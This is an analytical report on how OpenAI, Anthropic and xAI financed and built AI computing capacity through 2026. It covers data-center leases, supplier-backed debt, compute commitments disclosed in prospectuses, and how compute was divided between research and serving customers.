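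Later plans were smaller, though they cover a shorter period. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. By July the forecast had risen to $750 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 李 in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元*. That same month, OpenAI gave a figure of $856 billion in a presentation prepared for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the February figure covered compute while the presentation's covered "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a change of definition.

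The same presentation forecast that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. That requires growth of about 77% a year, much slower than the threefold growth of 2024 and 2025. Over those five years OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in, down from the $305 billion shortfall it had expected in May. According to Stan, the shortfall could shrink while planned spending grew because partners are financing much of the construction.

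The plan depends heavily on that growth. If revenue grew by 50% a year instead of 77%, it would reach only about $182 billion in 2030, roughly half the forecast. Amodei described this danger, but OpenAI has several ways to slow down. Friar says the company commits money in stages as demand appears and asks suppliers for flexible contracts. She adds in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects go ahead. OpenAI hasn't published the contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $856 billion it could avoid paying if demand fell short.

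### Stargate

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank launched Stargate, OpenAI's main construction program, in January 2025 with a target of 10 GW and an expected cost of $500 billion over four years. That September they announced five more American sites, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025) reported. Oracle was the partner at three of them, in Texas, New Mexico and the Midwest.

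The first campus, in Abilene, Texas, is running, and OpenAI was already training frontier models there when it published *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. The New Mexico campus is still under construction. Oracle owns the chips there, and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold about 5.1 million H100e in late 2028, almost three times OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

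Other parts of the program met delays and setbacks in 2026. The trade publication DIGITIMES reported in February that delays were leading OpenAI to seek cloud capacity elsewhere, and in March that OpenAI and Oracle were rethinking an expansion in Texas. In April OpenAI paused a project in Britain, citing energy costs. By July it had left some British and Norwegian projects and paused the expansion of its main Texas campus, according to 李.

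In 2026 OpenAI dropped or slowed several of its shared projects and signed a lease far larger than any of them. *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described the shift in June as a "pivot from building to renting compute", which is only partly right. Oracle already owned the chips at the New Mexico site, so OpenAI had never planned to own everything in Stargate. Six weeks after the article, OpenAI also announced a campus in Georgia that it was developing itself.

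### Ohio, Georgia and TensorWave

The big lease is for a campus on the site of a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. Its computing equipment will draw about 8 GW, according to OpenAI (2026). That is more than four times the capacity the company had running at the end of 2025. Most headlines give the campus's size as 10 GW, which is the new power generation planned for the site.

SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI expects to get the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest in stages until 2032. It starts paying for each part only when that part is ready, so SB Energy bears much of the cost of construction delays. OpenAI bears the risk that it won't need the capacity in, say, 2040. The later stages also need new power plants and transmission lines, and the whole project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

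Lenders might hesitate to finance a 20-year lease to a company that spends more than it earns, so Nvidia has agreed to support the borrowing for the land, power and buildings behind the first 4.25 GW. If OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the campus, SB Energy may have to sell it at a loss, and Nvidia would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of that loss (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). An earlier version of the guarantee reportedly covered up to $250 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*).

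Nvidia takes this risk because the campus will use only its chips. Each generation of chips installed there could total about 1.5 million GPUs and bring Nvidia $150–200 billion in revenue, according to DataCenterNews.

An arrangement like this reduces the tradeoff OpenAI faces between buying early and waiting for better chips. Land, power and buildings take the longest to prepare and last for decades, so committing to them early makes sense. OpenAI can wait to choose a chip generation until a building is nearly ready, then replace the chips when a better generation comes out. In exchange, it gives up the option to use another company's chips at its largest site.

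OpenAI announced the Georgia campus, called Project Camellia, in July 2026. It is designing and developing the campus itself instead of leasing it from an operator, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). OpenAI had already built several generations of data centers with partners, and it hoped that leading the design would make the next one cheaper and faster. The full project would cost more than $30 billion, not counting the chips. OpenAI was also talking to possible partners about financing, so it may not own the whole campus.

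Georgia Power has contracted to supply OpenAI's planned Georgia campus with 3.2 GW of electricity, in stages from 2028 to 2032. The design, financing and operating model were all unfinished when BTW Media's *OpenAI plans 3.2GW Georgia data centre campus* described the project. Cooling and other overheads will take some of the power. If the share is similar to Ohio's, about 2.6 GW would be left for computing equipment.

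The third deal is much smaller and will deliver sooner. In November 2026 TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD chips, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts for six years. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reports that the first part should start running in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. The deal turns part of OpenAI's previously announced partnership with AMD into contracted capacity. TensorWave is the first specialist AI cloud company that OpenAI and AMD have publicly named as a supplier under that partnership.

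| Capacity | Size | Stage | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | Running | – |
| New Mexico (Stargate) | 5.1 million H100e (projected) | Under construction | Late 2028 |
| TensorWave | 0.46 GW | Contracted | First half of 2027 to early 2028 |
| Ohio | about 8 GW | Lease signed, but permits and financing not complete | 2028 to 2032 |
| Georgia | 3.2 GW of electricity | Electricity contracted, other terms unsettled in July 2026 | 2028 to 2032 |

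These amounts shouldn't be added together. They use different measures, and the table leaves out most of OpenAI's cloud contracts.

### Plans for 2027

In April 2026, OpenAI expected its capacity to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts in 2027. To get there from 1.9 GW, it would have to grow at least fivefold in two years. This is ambitious, but slower than in the previous two years, when its capacity tripled each year.

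OpenAI may now lower that target. On November 4, the day after the American midterm elections, its executives discussed revising their expectations for 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Candidates who wanted to restrict new data centers had won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, all states where OpenAI has large projects. The company hadn't announced any cuts, delays or cancellations by November 6.

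That day Friar told CNBC that the expansion would go ahead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026). She also said OpenAI was raising new capital and that its business had grown 70% from the second quarter to the third. Both accounts can be true, since a company can keep building while expecting some sites to open later.

The elections probably matter more for 2028 and after than for 2027. Because data centers take so long to build, most of those opening in 2027 must already be under construction or running for another customer. The Ohio and Georgia projects were never going to supply anything that year. They still need many approvals, and local resistance had been growing well before November. Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed an order in July aimed at a one-year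 moratorium on new data centers by large technology companies.

OpenAI responded to the elections with promises to local residents. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI will pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need and use less power when the grid is under strain. In Georgia, the utility can cut OpenAI's supply by up to 1 GW at such times, almost a third of the total. OpenAI would then have to pause some work or move it elsewhere, which is easier for experiments than for requests from customers waiting for answers.

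### The April 2026 memo

The forecast for 2027 comes from a memo that OpenAI sent to some of its investors in April 2026, with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI argued in the memo that buying early had given it a lasting advantage over Anthropic. It estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, 3–4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7–8 GW at the end of 2027. It put its own capacity at 1.9 GW in 2025 and planned about 30 GW for 2030. According to Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, OpenAI wrote that the "gap matters because compute is now a product constraint."

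In late 2025, Amodei said that some companies were taking reckless risks with their spending. OpenAI replied in the memo that his caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive."

OpenAI stood to gain from this argument. It had recently raised $122 billion, partly to pay for its compute, and some investors doubted that it should be spending so much. Anthropic had just announced a more powerful model, Mythos, and was considering a stock market listing that would compete for the same investors' money. All the figures for Anthropic were OpenAI's estimates. Anthropic responded only by pointing to an earlier statement in which its finance chief called its approach to expansion "disciplined".

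The memo's comparison for 2025 is nevertheless fairly accurate. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of that year are 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic and 1.74 million for OpenAI. By these estimates, Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's computing power, close to the 74% implied by the memo's gigawatt figures. The error ranges overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI.

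The forecasts are weaker evidence because they compare OpenAI's plans with its own guesses about a competitor. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, a newsletter post by taekim that sided with OpenAI, reports that OpenAI had "identified" just over 8 GW. A source told the newsletter that OpenAI could see where another 14 GW would come from. That total of 22 GW leaves about 8 GW of the 2030 plan without a known source, and identified capacity is not necessarily under contract. OpenAI's guesses about Anthropic could also go out of date quickly. Within a month of the memo, Anthropic had agreed to rent Colossus from SpaceX.

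The evidence on sales is mixed. Anthropic had struggled to keep its services online that spring, so it probably lost business for lack of chips. But its annualized revenue had just passed $30 billion on a smaller fleet than OpenAI's. Even if Anthropic had grown to 2 GW by then, it was earning about $15 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with about $10 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2025. More compute lets a developer serve more customers, but how much they pay depends on which products it sells and to whom.

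The published parts of the memo are mostly about products and customers and offer little evidence that OpenAI's early buying sped up its research. The best public evidence on that question is how OpenAI has divided its chips.

### How much was left for research

In 2024 about 70% of OpenAI's compute spending went to research, by the estimate described earlier. In 2025 the share was about half. If OpenAI divided its end-of-year fleets in the same proportions as each year's spending, its research compute still grew from about 275,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to about 900,000 a year later.

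Most of the remaining growth went to serving customers. If research had kept its 70% share, it would have had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The shift fits Amodei's model, in which research gets the computing power that customers don't use. OpenAI was serving around a billion users by the following year. But the figures don't rule out that OpenAI chose to put more of its chips into products even if researchers could have made good use of them.

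In this case the large purchases mattered a great deal. If OpenAI's fleet had only doubled in 2025, the roughly 870,000 H100e that customers needed would have exceeded the whole fleet and left nothing for research. OpenAI would presumably have turned some customers away before that happened, but it would have had to choose between sales and experiments much more often.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

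OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Until then, each new generation of its GPT models had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had far more chips by then. OpenAI hasn't published the amounts, so the comparison is based on estimates.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where training compute was most useful. Developers train a model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems, increasingly through reinforcement learning on practice tasks. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

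Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make good use of much more post-training. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could match its overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The final run would then cost $22 million instead of $202 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies from one test to another.

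This explains how GPT-5 could be better with less training compute, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Such a model would presumably have been better still.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experiments and possibly the training data. Developers have to test post-training methods before relying on them in a big run, and each test takes more compute on a larger model. By a common rule of thumb, developers increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, so a model pretrained with a tenth of the compute is about a third of the size. Each test then takes roughly a third of the compute, and a team with a fixed number of chips can run about three times as many.

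OpenAI was also in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been better at coding for some time, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A new pretraining run on the scale of GPT-4.5 would have taken several months, and post-training would have added more time.

The cost of the final run can't have been the main obstacle. In Epoch AI's example, the smaller run saves $180 million, about 2% of the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI was then expected to spend on research compute in 2025. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because the experiments used more even though the final run used less.

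Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips, GPT-4.5's final run would have occupied 15% to 36% of the research compute OpenAI had at the end of 2024 while it lasted. A year later, a run of that size would have taken only 4% to 11%. A developer with more chips can therefore continue more of its experiments during a large run.

Timing also matters. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily through 2025, it had about 820,000 H100e in the middle of the year, when the company was preparing GPT-5, and 1.74 million at the end. Getting the same chips six months earlier would have roughly doubled the compute available for that work. OpenAI could then have tested its post-training methods on larger models or tried more of them on small ones. However, more chips would have done less to speed up collecting good practice tasks, and nobody outside the company knows whether a shortage of chips or of tasks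 was holding GPT-5 back.

A simpler explanation for part of the choice is that a smaller model is cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller one. Still, a model that needs fewer chips to serve users leaves more for experiments.

Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at $2 million, it would match the $20 million spent on pretraining after four months and reach $200 million after eight. Further increases would cost as much as scaling up pretraining had before. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. According to a record OpenAI published in November 2026, its pretraining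 did improve unusually fast that year, but better methods could account for some of the improvement.

OpenAI still faces these choices despite having a larger fleet. "Right now we have to make hard decisions on what models we actually train," Brockman said in mid-2026, as quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. He doubted that the shortage would ease soon.

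## Anthropic: smaller early commitments, then rapid expansion

Anthropic bought computing power more cautiously than OpenAI and ran short of it in early 2026. It spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion in the same years. Computing power still made up about 70% of Anthropic's total costs in 2025, according to the company's projections from that December.

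According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said at the DealBook Summit, also in December 2025, that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. A company that does this can still have enough compute if growth beats that scenario, because a dollar of compute can support several dollars of sales. Suppose each dollar spent on inference brings in $3, as in Amodei's model, and the developer buys $50 billion of compute because it is confident of at least $50 billion in revenue. It would have about $17 billion of compute left for research if revenue were $100 billion, and none if revenue reached $150 billion.

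### Project Rainier and the gap with OpenAI

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 (90% range 145,000 to 298,000) and about 1.2 million a year later. That is almost sixfold growth, somewhat faster than OpenAI's.

Roughly half of the 2025 fleet was in Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic and filled with its own Trainium2 chips. The main campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 of these chips by the end of the year, equal to 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, holds about 200,000 H100e and probably serves Anthropic too. The middle estimate for the whole fleet doesn't depend much on how many of the chips were Trainium2. It would be 1.3 million H100e if they drew 20% of Anthropic's power and 1.11 million if they drew 80%.

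The two main sources on Anthropic's compute give different estimates of how far it was behind OpenAI. OpenAI's memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, or 74% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's.

Timing explains part of the difference. The power figures are for the end of the year, while the spending covers all twelve months, and Anthropic's fleet was growing faster. If both fleets grew at a steady rate during 2025, Anthropic's averaged about 560,000 H100e and OpenAI's about 900,000. The ratio of those averages is 63%, still well above 42%.

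Price could explain the rest. Dividing each company's bill by its average capacity gives about $1.40 per H100e-hour for Anthropic and $2.10 for OpenAI. That difference is plausible because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's. Or Anthropic may have paid more than $1.40 but received most of its new chips late in the year. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic's bill would have covered an average of about 375,000 H100e, which fits if most of the new capacity started running in the last two months.

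Two other factors make the puzzle harder. Anthropic's bill included the computing power that Amazon and other cloud companies used to sell Claude, its AI model, to their own customers. This was roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute, and OpenAI's bill had no equivalent, so removing it would make Anthropic's spending look even smaller. And if OpenAI's memo was biased, it probably understated Anthropic's capacity, since the two companies compete.

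Anthropic ended 2025 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power, though it spent less than half as much that year. Its caution had reduced its capacity less than one would expect from the difference in spending.

### The shortage of early 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue then more than doubled in two months, reaching $19 billion by the end of February, according to The Information. By the end of March it was $30 billion, more than three times the level at the start of the year. Computing capacity couldn't keep up, rising by only 20% to 30% in those three months if it was growing steadily toward the 3–4 GW that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have by December.

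Customers soon noticed that Claude had become less reliable, and paying users ran into usage limits and outages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that when Anthropic capped usage during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

The shortage also affected how Anthropic trained and released models. It scheduled training around peak hours, and a source told Axios this was meant to reduce costs. In a draft blog post it accidentally made public, Anthropic called its next big model, Claude Mythos, "very expensive" to serve and said the model would have to become much more efficient before a general release.

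It is hard to say how much business Anthropic lost. Despite the outages, its revenue more than doubled, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, though it might have grown even faster with more chips. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, by which time Anthropic had much more compute. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, attributes the slowdown mainly to models that users liked less than OpenAI's, and mentions that demand may also be seasonal (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Williams raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation (*Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026).

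### New contracts and the price of buying late

Anthropic responded with much larger contracts. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic committed in April 2026 to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic. From May to October, Anthropic signed several deals with SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. The table shows what Anthropic had promised its main suppliers by late October, as listed in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

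| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Commitment | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased chips and equipment | $161.2 billion | – |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs in SpaceX's data centers | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Google | Cloud capacity, including TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | 2033 |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Trainium | at least $110.0 billion | 2036 |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | at least $44.9 billion | 2033 |

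These are multi-gigawatt deals. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt-year, the minimum payments to Google would cover an average of about 1.1 to 1.6 GW, and the full SpaceX amount would cover about 2.2 to 3.3 GW. The minimum commitment to Amazon, spread over ten years, would cover only about 1 GW, but Anthropic may well buy more.

Most of this capacity will take years to arrive, so Anthropic also bought whatever it could get immediately. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. That compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The SpaceX rental may be a large part of the $5.0 billion, since either side can end it on 90 days' notice.

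| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | All compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The compute figures for the first and third quarters come from subtracting reported amounts. The third-quarter figure relies on the nine-month increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%, reported in AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). It is also consistent with AdValorem's finding that the share of revenue left after paying for compute fell from 52% to 42%.

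Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, soon after its worst compute shortage. This fits Amodei's view that a profit mostly means the developer underestimated demand. Compute caused most of the swing back to a loss in the third quarter, but that quarter also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

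Anthropic hasn't said how much extra it pays for short-term compute. If the premium is 30% to 50%, then $1.2–1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion is the extra cost of buying late. To avoid the premium, Anthropic would have had to commit perhaps a year earlier to about $3.5 billion of additional compute per quarter. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Paying a premium once the customers had arrived seems reasonable compared with the risk of committing to more compute than its revenue could cover. The estimate excludes any sales Anthropic lost in the spring, and the company was lucky that others had any capacity to rent.

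Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it through a program called Anthropic Direct. Under this program, partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic is doing this partly to rely less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

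### How suppliers backed the $50 billion build-out

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, so it could not pay for this itself, and lenders had little history to judge it by. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan: $34.5 billion for TPUs and $15.2 billion for the data centers that will house them. Separate companies borrowed this money and repay it with the rent Anthropic owes them.

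AI XPV Platform borrows money to buy racks of TPU chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lending, along with Blackstone and several global banks. AI XPV borrows in stages as the racks arrive and expects to have spent about $24 billion by summer 2027. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom would have to cover the protected lenders' losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

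Suppose Anthropic defaulted when AI XPV still owed $20 billion to the lenders that Broadcom protects and $3 billion to the others, and the racks sold for $12 billion. The protected lenders are repaid first, so they would get all $12 billion and the others would get nothing. Broadcom would pay the protected lenders the remaining $8 billion they were owed.

The unprotected lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the largest protected group, which is lending $24 billion. On that amount, the difference is about $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this figure as an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth to lenders, because the protected group also gets repaid first and would have charged less even without the promise.

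For the data centers, a developer that already has a site with power and permits sets up a project company. The project company borrows the construction money, builds the data center and owns it. Fluidstack rents the finished building, and Anthropic rents the capacity from Fluidstack. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

| Site | Developer | Power for computing | Debt |
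|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion |
| Abernathy | A joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |

On average, the project companies borrowed about $11 million per megawatt. The chips require roughly three times as much borrowing per megawatt, so most of the debt is for TPUs.

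At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, so it is responsible for cost overruns. If Fluidstack stops paying after a building opens, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The lenders still charge 7.75% interest, more than most of the protected chip lenders do. Epoch AI thinks the rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

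Broadcom and Google take on these risks because they make money when Anthropic uses more TPUs. Other suppliers do something similar. According to Forlini, the prospectus shows potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit the leading developers in the near term. The evidence is fairly good, because investors arranged much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue took off. But this method of financing may not work as well at a larger scale. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip lease as the first deal in a program for more than 20 GW by 2028. If Broadcom supported all of it in the same proportion, its maximum exposure could reach roughly $500 billion, and lenders would have more reason to doubt that Broadcom could pay.

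It also took a long time to turn the money into compute. Anthropic announced the plan two months before its sales took off, but the racks had only begun to arrive by August 2026. Although Anthropic had no trouble finding lenders, the build-out came too late to relieve the spring shortage.

### Did customers take compute away from research?

In Amodei's model, research gets whatever compute customers don't use, so strong sales should leave less for researchers. Outsiders can test this against Anthropic's own accounts in its prospectus, which it first published on October 26, 2026.

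Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, 135% more than a year earlier, and $9.7 billion on "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development. If both figures covered only compute, research and development would have accounted for 80% of the total.

They can't both be, because Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense in that half-year was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn's own article also suggests this, because it says that Anthropic makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute. That was true in the second quarter if compute cost $5.6 billion. If compute had cost $12.1 billion over the half-year, revenue would have been only $1.35 per dollar of compute.

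The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including salaries and stock awards. This is consistent with operating costs of $17.0 billion for the half-year, which would leave $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else after subtracting research and the cost of serving customers.

A better estimate of research compute starts from the total and subtracts the cost of serving customers:

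| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| All compute | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Serving customers | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Compute for research and other uses | about $1.3 billion | about $6.5 billion |
| Research and other uses, share of compute | 56% | 73% |

By this estimate, spending on research compute grew about fivefold while revenue grew fourteenfold, and research's share of the total rose. The last two rows are approximate. The cost of serving customers may include non-chip costs such as customer support and may leave out compute for free users. "Other uses" includes Anthropic employees using Claude for their work.

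The biggest reason for doubt is that serving customers looks surprisingly cheap. Each dollar spent on it brought in $6.80 of revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.14 a year earlier. More efficient models and higher-paying customers could explain much of this, but some of the cost may also appear elsewhere in the accounts. If the true cost in 2026 was twice as high, research and other uses would have received about $4.1 billion, or 46% of the total. That is a smaller share for research than a year earlier but about three times as much money, so it is fairly certain that research spending rose, even if its share did not.

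The accounts therefore don't support the simplest version of the claim, that strong demand leaves researchers with less compute than before. Amodei's model assumes that total compute is fixed, which is roughly true over a few weeks or months. But Anthropic nearly tripled its compute spending over the first three quarters of 2026. Higher sales gave it the money and a reason to rent more.

The claim is better supported for shorter periods. Anthropic manages all its compute as one interchangeable pool, and when it moved training away from peak hours, it was giving customers priority over researchers. But it also limited paying customers in the spring, and probably around half or more of its compute spending in that half-year went to things other than serving them. It seems to have protected much of its research and let some customers wait. The shortage later reduced Anthropic's profit, because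 the company rented expensive capacity to serve more people.

None of this shows whether researchers had as much compute as they wanted. Chip rental prices rose during 2026, so five times the spending may have bought less than five times the compute. The spending figures contain no evidence that the spring shortage led to the models users disliked in the summer, but this remains possible because the figures don't show which experiments Anthropic postponed.

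### What the commitment totals count

Articles about the prospectus give very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, mainly because the October version gave the total only as "more than $" followed by an empty space, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Journalists had to add up the contracts themselves, and they included different ones.

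| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $269 billion | Rijo | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| at least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts with those three, SpaceX and smaller providers such as Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026–2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
| up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts plus chip leases |
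| roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rounded total for all compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase commitments and leases, from the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, from the November 10 amendment |

The $475 billion and $750 billion figures are consistent, because the first leaves out up to $275 billion in chip leases. Broadcom's $161.2 billion is the largest known part of those leases. Forlini's total is harder to reconcile with these figures. Her article says that Anthropic signed the $417 billion on December 31, 2025, but this is very unlikely, since its annualized revenue was then about $9 billion and it reached its biggest deals with Amazon and SpaceX months later. The prospectus may instead count new contracts from that date.

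The November totals are the best ones to use because they are Anthropic's own and cover both purchases and leases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that they include agreements signed after September 30 and leases that haven't started. About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that still depend on certain conditions or can be cancelled, leaving about $680 billion in firmer commitments. The totals exclude contracts without a fixed price, which could cost another $150–175 billion as capacity arrives.

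Almost half of the money is due from 2031 to 2045, so the nearer payments are more useful for judging the risk. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. It then owes an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To cover that, revenue would have to rise about 70% above its third-quarter level, and more to pay for staff and other expenses.

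Anthropic can survive a bad year more easily than it could when Amodei first explained his caution. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of payments at the current rate. The stock sale proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) would raise another $56–63 billion before fees. But if Anthropic still plans around the 10th percentile, its low-growth scenario must now include annual revenue of well over $100 billion before the end of the decade.

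## xAI: building one large cluster quickly

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when OpenAI already had a long lead, and tried to catch up by building a bigger cluster than anyone else within months. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI. xAI built its data centers very quickly, and its models led some rankings in 2025, but in May 2026 SpaceX began renting a large part of its computing power to Anthropic, a competitor.

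xAI didn't buy everything at once. It added chips in blocks of roughly 100,000 or more, several months apart. Its capital spending was $0.5 billion in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each block was very large compared with the company's sales, so xAI is still the best example of a developer that bought far ahead of demand.

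### Colossus 1

At Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI got its first cluster running in 122 days, partly by moving into an existing factory. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the benchmark assumes an empty site.

Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e on September 2, 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 122-day build began around early May. It had 200,000 H100e by February 2025. It was the world's largest AI data center for less than ten months, until Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic reached 300,000 H100e in June 2025.

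The site later grew to about 276,000 H100e, with 340 megawatts of power for computing and an estimated cost of $12.9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. *SpaceX*, from the newsletter robonomics, assumes a mix of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, which comes to almost the same total in H100e.

### Gas turbines and permits

Waiting for a large grid connection would have delayed the project, so xAI generated most of its own electricity with gas turbines and used large batteries to steady the supply. SemiAnalysis counted about 1,140 megawatts of turbines for xAI's two Memphis sites, of which about 460 were running or under construction in 2025. Roughly 240 megawatts were at Colossus 1, and a joint venture between xAI and Solaris, a turbine supplier, was to own the other 900.

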